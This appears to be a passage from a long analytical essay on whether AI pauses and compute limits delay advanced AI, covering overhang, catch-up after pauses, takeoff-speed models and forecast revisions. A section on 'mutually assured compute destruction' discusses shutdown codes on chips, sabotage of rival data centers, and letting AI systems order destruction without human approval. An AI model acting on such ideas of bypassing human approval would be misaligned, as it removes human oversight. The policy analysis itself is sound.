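*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* estimates the peak speed of takeoff instead of its date. In the model, capability comes from investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each can improve by a fixed number of orders of magnitude, and the improvement still available is its overhang. Takeoff begins when developers have used 36 orders of magnitude across the three, matching the $10^{36}$ FLOP that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model requires for full automation.

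Before takeoff, developers use up the same percentage of each remaining pool every year. Once takeoff begins, the basic rate is 100 times higher, and they use up the software pool fastest. Because takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, a developer that reaches that level by spending more has made less software progress by then and has more left to make during takeoff.

If developers scale up investment three times as fast before takeoff, this effect raises the peak speed only from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. But a larger training cluster can also run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. In the model, a hundred times more investment allows ten times as many copies, which do about three times as much research. When this extra research is included, the peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Most of the danger from extra spending in the model therefore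 depends on the assumption that larger clusters will run more AI researchers.

If investment would reach its ceiling before takeoff anyway, spending more early on doesn't raise the peak, so the developer starts takeoff with the same investment either way. Early spending speeds takeoff only when slower growth later doesn't offset it.

Pausing software research has much the same effect as extra investment, because developers then rely more on chips to reach takeoff. Limits on compute look better by the model's logic, because a developer short of chips would need better software to start takeoff and would have fewer AI researchers when it did. But if governments lifted the limit just as takeoff began, the developer would also have more room to increase investment.

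The model's author checked the result by making chip spending grow faster in the Full Takeoff Model, and takeoff also became faster. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The author chose several parameters arbitrarily, worked on the model for 33 hours and warns that it may be wrong in important ways.

A reader also objects that the room to increase investment doubles every couple of years as the world buys more AI chips, rather than staying fixed. Spending more today would use up some of that room before it grew, whereas a cap on training runs would let it keep growing until the cap ended.

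### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Critics of an AI pause argue that it would replace years of gradual progress with a sudden jump. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that governments would leave chip development alone because chips have many other uses. If performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Ending the pause all at once would make those gains available for training immediately. Developers would have less time to notice dangerous behaviour in one AI system and fix it before building the next. The essay argues that lifting the pause gradually would only partly solve this, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

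Better hardware alone would not erase the delay, though. If hardware improved 16-fold during a ten-year pause that stopped all other progress, the pause would still delay AI by almost nine years, because effective compute grows 16-fold in about 14 months at recent rates. A much larger jump after the pause would also require more chips, more money or better algorithms.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would slow all of these. Lower demand from AI developers would reduce chip research, chip production and the number of people entering the field. Many steps also have to happen in order, so using up an overhang might take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. Even under the critics' assumptions, a pause loses valuable time with advanced AI only if developers use up the overhang in less time than an ordinary takeoff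 would have taken. If that takeoff would have lasted a couple of years, they would have to use up the overhang within months.

One reader replied that a three-year pause could end with a training run 32,000 times larger in effective compute. The estimate multiplies a 64-fold improvement in chips by a 64-fold improvement in algorithms and an eightfold increase in spending. At the rates measured since, the same calculation gives a much smaller figure:

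| Source of growth over three years | Reader's estimate | At measured rates for chips and software |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 64x | 3.3x |
| Algorithms | 64x | 27x |
| Spending, at the reader's 2x a year | 8x | 8x |
| Total | About 32,000x | About 700x |

Three years of unrestricted progress at 10.7x a year would have multiplied effective compute by about 1,200. The corrected figure is close to that, which would mean nearly complete catch-up, but it assumes that the pause doesn't slow progress in algorithms or chips. If algorithms also stopped improving, effective compute would jump about 26-fold when the pause ended.

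The two sides disagree partly because they have different policies in mind. Another reader agrees that the delay would persist if a pause covered all AI research, but thinks "90% of the problem with overhang" would remain if governments paused only the largest training runs, because companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. Some readers also pointed to Nvidia's sales of graphics cards for games, but now that spending on AI chips is so large, those sales are a weaker reason to expect chip production to continue under a training cap.

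Stein-Perlman expects progress to catch up partially after a limit is lifted. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would go better if they had already done one of $10^{27}$ FLOP. AI products also bring in revenue, attract researchers and generate data. A developer that stopped improving its products would lose some of these benefits and could not recover them just by using more chips.

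AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of rapid catch-up after an outside interruption. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Progress was very fast for the next two years, but not quite enough to reach the old trend.

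AI Impacts suggests that rebounds are rare because governments seldom remove restrictions completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. In 1974, scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA, and when the pause ended, strict guidelines replaced it.

This is useful evidence that a pause doesn't always cause a rebound. It is weaker evidence about a training cap that leaves millions of chips in use. Under such a cap, AI companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, much as jet engines kept improving for military and commercial aircraft while no one was breaking the land speed record.

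### Giving each side the power to destroy the other's chips

Of these proposals, the one with the largest compute stockpile is Plan A, which lets compute keep growing while it holds back algorithms. AI Futures Project warns that the excess compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement ended. The danger is smaller under domestic limits, which probably can't last as long.

Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who are a year away from superintelligence when a deal begins in 2029. By 2033, new data centers might shorten the remaining time to a month, even if AI made no other progress.

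Davidson, writing for Forethought, calculates a larger effect. Using AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute affects an intelligence explosion, he finds that Plan A's build-up would make such an explosion 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is much less reliable than the 2033 figure because it extends a rough estimate across four orders of magnitude and leaves out the time that experiments take to finish.

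A build-up of chips could also allow an explosion that a shortage of compute would have prevented. In the CES formula, a hundred times as many chips would raise a ceiling on research speed from 4 times today's speed to 400 times. Davidson adds that a country breaking the deal could immediately use all the algorithms that regulators had banned. Fear of this might lead its rivals to break the deal first.

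AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let either the US or China destroy data centers built since their deal began. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other. Each country would also build its data centers within the other's reach, the US in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada. If one side tried to seize the other's data centers, the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on either country's territory.

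An earlier proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on sabotage that countries can already carry out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and that this threat would deter such bids. Under Plan A, both countries would instead agree in advance to make their new data centers easy to destroy.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a violation might take days. By then, the explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its best AI to another site. It might also have disabled the shutdown codes and sent troops to defend its data centers. AI Futures Project wants developers to publish research logs as they go so that everyone can spot violations quickly, but a determined government could try to falsify them.

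Davidson's biggest worry is that a country would choose not to retaliate against a violation. The expectation of a counterattack, which deters nuclear powers from attacking, would here be a reason to let the violation pass. If China destroyed American data centers, it would lose its own too, and the US might already have saved its new algorithms. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. One remedy Davidson suggests is letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval.

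Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and thinks they should be, so that neither country destroys the other's chips over a trade dispute. He also accepts that governments might hesitate if a violation seemed likely to turn out well. He still thinks the world would be safer than without a deal, because researchers and regulators would have had several more years to prepare.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is not to build the chips. Davidson leans toward this approach, and Kokotajlo calls it "a very reasonable alternative plan". But Kokotajlo also sees a safety benefit in having more compute. If a safer kind of AI needed ten times as much compute, developers with a fast-growing stock would have enough to use it after a year or two. With a fixed stock, using it would slow them down tenfold.

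## Do compute-based models overstate what limits can achieve?

Over decades, compute limits would probably achieve less than these models predict, because researchers would have time to find methods that need far fewer chips. Over a few years, the models err in both directions, and some may understate the delay. Past data can't correct either error, because compute grew steadily throughout the period they cover.

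### Compute, staff and ability grew together

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of AI agents both grew by a little over 3x a year, while OpenAI's staff grew 1.6x a year. Suppose the horizon's growth rate $g_h$ depends on the growth rates of compute, $g_C$, and staff, $g_L$:

$$g_h = a\,g_C + b\,g_L$$

Since all three rates stayed roughly constant, the data supply one equation for two unknowns. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Very different weights fit equally well:

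| Explanation | $a$ | $b$ | Horizon growth if compute freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute did everything | 1 | 0 | None |
| Each did half | 0.5 | 1.3 | Half the old rate |
| Staff did everything | 0 | 2.5 | Unchanged |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* narrows the range by testing families of AI models that share the same algorithms. The test supports a direct effect of training compute, which rules out the last row. It can't show what caused the software progress, and the paper acknowledges that other models would fit the data just as well.

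Their estimate of software progress is also uncertain, at 3.5x a year with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. If training compute would otherwise grow 4x a year and software progress needs no compute, freezing training compute slows overall progress by a factor of 3 when software improves 2x a year, and by a factor of 1.4 when it improves 37x. If software progress does need compute, the freeze could eventually stop progress altogether.

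The paper adds that compute and staff may slow down together, because the same investment pays for both. That is true when funding runs out. Under a legal limit on chips, developers would still have the money and could spend it on researchers or training data, so the past relationship may overstate the limit's effect.

### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

Much of compute's importance in these models comes from the modellers' assumptions. AI Futures Project says only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Still, AI companies spend a large share of their research budgets on compute, which they would be unlikely to do if experiments contributed little.

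Compute could also matter less if something else slows AI progress. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If good data ran short first, developers would have less use for extra chips, and taking chips away would cause less delay. The group's forecasts since August 2026 also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A limit adds less delay if regulation or public opposition would have slowed progress anyway.

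The models also assume full compliance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved \$3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is half a percent of the \$600 billion Dean expected the world to spend on AI data centers in 2026, but it matters more to a country with 5% of the world's compute.

Even a modest leak weakens a deep cut considerably. If a developer recovers a tenth of the compute that a tenfold cut was meant to remove, the real cut is 5.3-fold. If $\beta$ is 1 and each tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 2.5, the slowdown factor drops from 5 to 3.2. Users of the models can allow for this by entering the cut they expect instead of the one the law specifies.

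Developers would also change what they study. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project expects that a developer with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves this out, but the effect on a cut in the level of compute may be small. Even if researchers adapted so well that a tenfold cut reduced research effort by a factor of only 1.6, progress would still be 4 times slower with $\beta$ at 1, because training runs would be smaller too. The algorithms that save the most compute also tend to need large training runs.

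### Could a better algorithm bypass the limit?

A sufficiently efficient learning algorithm would make limits on large clusters almost irrelevant. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human brain uses such an algorithm. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to learn in much the same way throughout, and the design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes thinks language models use the wrong kind of algorithm and that researchers will eventually find the right one.

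Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could then train human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this. Byrnes also expects the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of research, whereas AI 2027 assumes millions. In that case, knowing what runs in every giant data center would help governments only a little.

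The essay doesn't defend the figure of one graphics card, but the argument works with a much higher one. Cotra's central estimate for the brain, $10^{15}$ operations per second, comes to about $10^{24}$ over 32 years. A thousand H100s could perform that many in about a month. (Cotra's lifetime anchor is much higher, at $10^{28}$, because it allows for machines learning less efficiently than brains.)

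Defenders of compute limits reply that most algorithmic progress so far has depended on scale. The MIT figure of roughly 90% supports this for language models, but it is weak evidence about a kind of algorithm that nobody has built. Sceptics also ask why, with so much money at stake, no one has found such an algorithm yet. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases as an example of a useful idea that took people a long time to adopt.

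One reader objects that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't identified a core algorithm for intelligence, if the brain has one. Another answers that training runs using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime became affordable only recently. If researchers need runs of that size to find the algorithm, a strict compute limit would also delay its discovery.

Byrnes's argument matters most if language models stall before they reach superintelligence. Byrnes expected them to, but accepted that they might not. The later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* again discusses brain-like AI as a qualitatively different next generation. But Byrnes had also expected language models to help with research in much the same way as earlier software tools, and METR now estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. That makes it more likely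 that the first superintelligence will be a language model, and compute limits would apply to it.

The risk of a bypass grows with the length of the delay. Byrnes expects human-level AI in "probably 5–25 years", which is a 5% chance each year if spread evenly over 2030 to 2050. In the AI Futures Model's runs, stopping compute growth in 2029 delayed superintelligence from mid-2031 to early 2035, and stopping it in 2027 delayed it until after 2044. At that rate, the chance that Byrnes's algorithm arrives during the added time is about 18% in the first case and over 60% in the second. Even someone who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong should therefore discount a predicted delay of decades more heavily than one of a few years.

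### A fixed threshold weakens as costs fall

Costs also fall without a new kind of algorithm. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They report that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well at 0.04 cents a question.

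These figures measure the cost of running AI, not training it. They are directly relevant to limits on inference compute, since the same score costs a tenth as much after about 11 months. They are a poor guide to training caps, because a model that is cheap to run may have learned from a much more expensive one through distillation. The rate of decline also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites costs falling 3.2x per year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5x on another.

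*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster than usually estimated. At three ability levels without the outliers that worried some readers, the fall is 16x to 26x a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, trend across published models | 3x | 25 months |
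| Cost of running AI, Roodman and Bye | 13x | 11 months |
| Training compute to match an existing model, low end | 16x | 10 months |
| Training compute to match an existing model, headline figure | 60x | 7 months |

The models already include falling training costs through the growth of $S$, so they overstate the effect of a cap only if software improves faster than they assume. Matching a known ability is easier than reaching a new one, so a training cap could hold back the frontier for years and still do little to stop last year's abilities from spreading. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it by a factor of three or more every year.

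Export controls are less vulnerable to falling costs, because they work by changing the ratio between two countries' compute. Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about competition from open models in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, so falling costs help leaders as well as followers.

### Reasons to expect a stronger effect

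Models that let new algorithms take effect without retraining can understate the delay. AI Futures Project corrected this in its model in August 2026, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

A cut would delay new architectures even more, because they need training from scratch. Suppose one takes three months to train at full compute. With a tenth of the chips, it would take 30 months. The developer could finish sooner by waiting for more efficient algorithms before starting. If software improves 3x a year, the quickest plan is to wait 11 months and then train for 11, which takes 22 months in total. That is about seven times as long as training at full compute, and the delay would be longer still if the cut also slowed software research.

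A cut in compute also reduces the number of AI researchers that a developer can run, and some models leave this out. In METR's equation, labour depends on human staff and the share of tasks that AI has automated, so AI labour uses no compute. Suppose the exponents are 0.7 for compute and 0.2 for labour, which is within METR's range for compute's share. A tenfold cut in compute then reduces research effort by a factor of 5. If AI did all the research and its labour also shrank tenfold, effort would fall by a factor of 8.

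The largest omission may be automated hardware research, which Davidson's model and *GATE* include but METR's note and the AI Futures Model don't. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about 1.5 years earlier than the AI Futures Model's. Lifland made this adjustment because the model lacks automated hardware research and wider economic automation.

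If a growth stop cancelled the gains from both, the model's predicted delay would be about 1.5 years too short. But the model overstates the effect of a spending cap because it leaves out automated chip research, which would let developers buy more compute with the same money.

### How accurate have the dates been?

AI Futures Project says the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, though the median of Davidson's simulations was 2043. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. Updating the inputs, without changing the basic equations, moved the prediction about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Like Cotra's, the old inputs would have exaggerated the delay from a one-off cut in compute.

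AI 2027 made the opposite error. A December 2025 update to its model moved the date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because of a change in how it models AI's contribution to research. The update breaks down the five-year version of the shift roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Years later |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 |
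| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 |

Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for an Automated Coder earlier again, by about two years, partly because coding agents improved faster than they had expected.

Their forecasts of when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks have changed even more over a longer period. The table gives each forecaster's median year.

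| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

In April 2026, both medians moved about 1.5 years earlier. The authors had considered 2027 only the most likely year, though several newspapers treated it as a confident prediction that was later abandoned. In August 2026, the group estimated that progress was somewhat slower than in AI 2027, at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

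A model can predict the date well and still get the effect of a compute limit wrong. The original AI 2027 model left out experiment compute and the newer one includes it, but both describe a world in which compute keeps growing. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that extrapolating time horizons, revenue and coding speed-ups gives similar dates for an Automated Coder. However, each method only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. All three then use the same equations for how research responds to compute, so their agreement doesn't test those equations. Kokotajlo also trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

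### What titotal's critique means for predicted delays

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. He argued that many different curves fit the same few data points, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with such weak conceptual and empirical support.

One criticism concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $t_1$ and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

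$$\frac{t_1}{1-d}$$

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before ($d = 0.9$), the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

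The choice of $d$ also affects predicted delays. A compute limit that made every doubling take twice as long would add 50 months when $d$ is 0.9 but 17 when $d$ is 0.7. The authors consider 0.7 too aggressive and relied partly on intuition to choose a median of 0.92 for their newer model.

The critique also exposed a bug in how the model estimated AI's effect on research speed. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model had AI multiplying the speed of research by 3, but the authors had intended 1.9. Fixing this moved the predicted date nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic and a few of the authors' own, the fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid titotal \$500 but rejected most of the other criticisms. They argued that people have to make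 decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

The bug's nine-month error is almost as large as the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean predict from a 15% cap on capabilities R&D. An error that shifts the restricted and unrestricted dates equally cancels out of the delay between them, so a predicted delay can be more reliable than either date. This error would not have cancelled out completely, because exaggerating how much AI speeds up research also leaves a limit less time to take effect.
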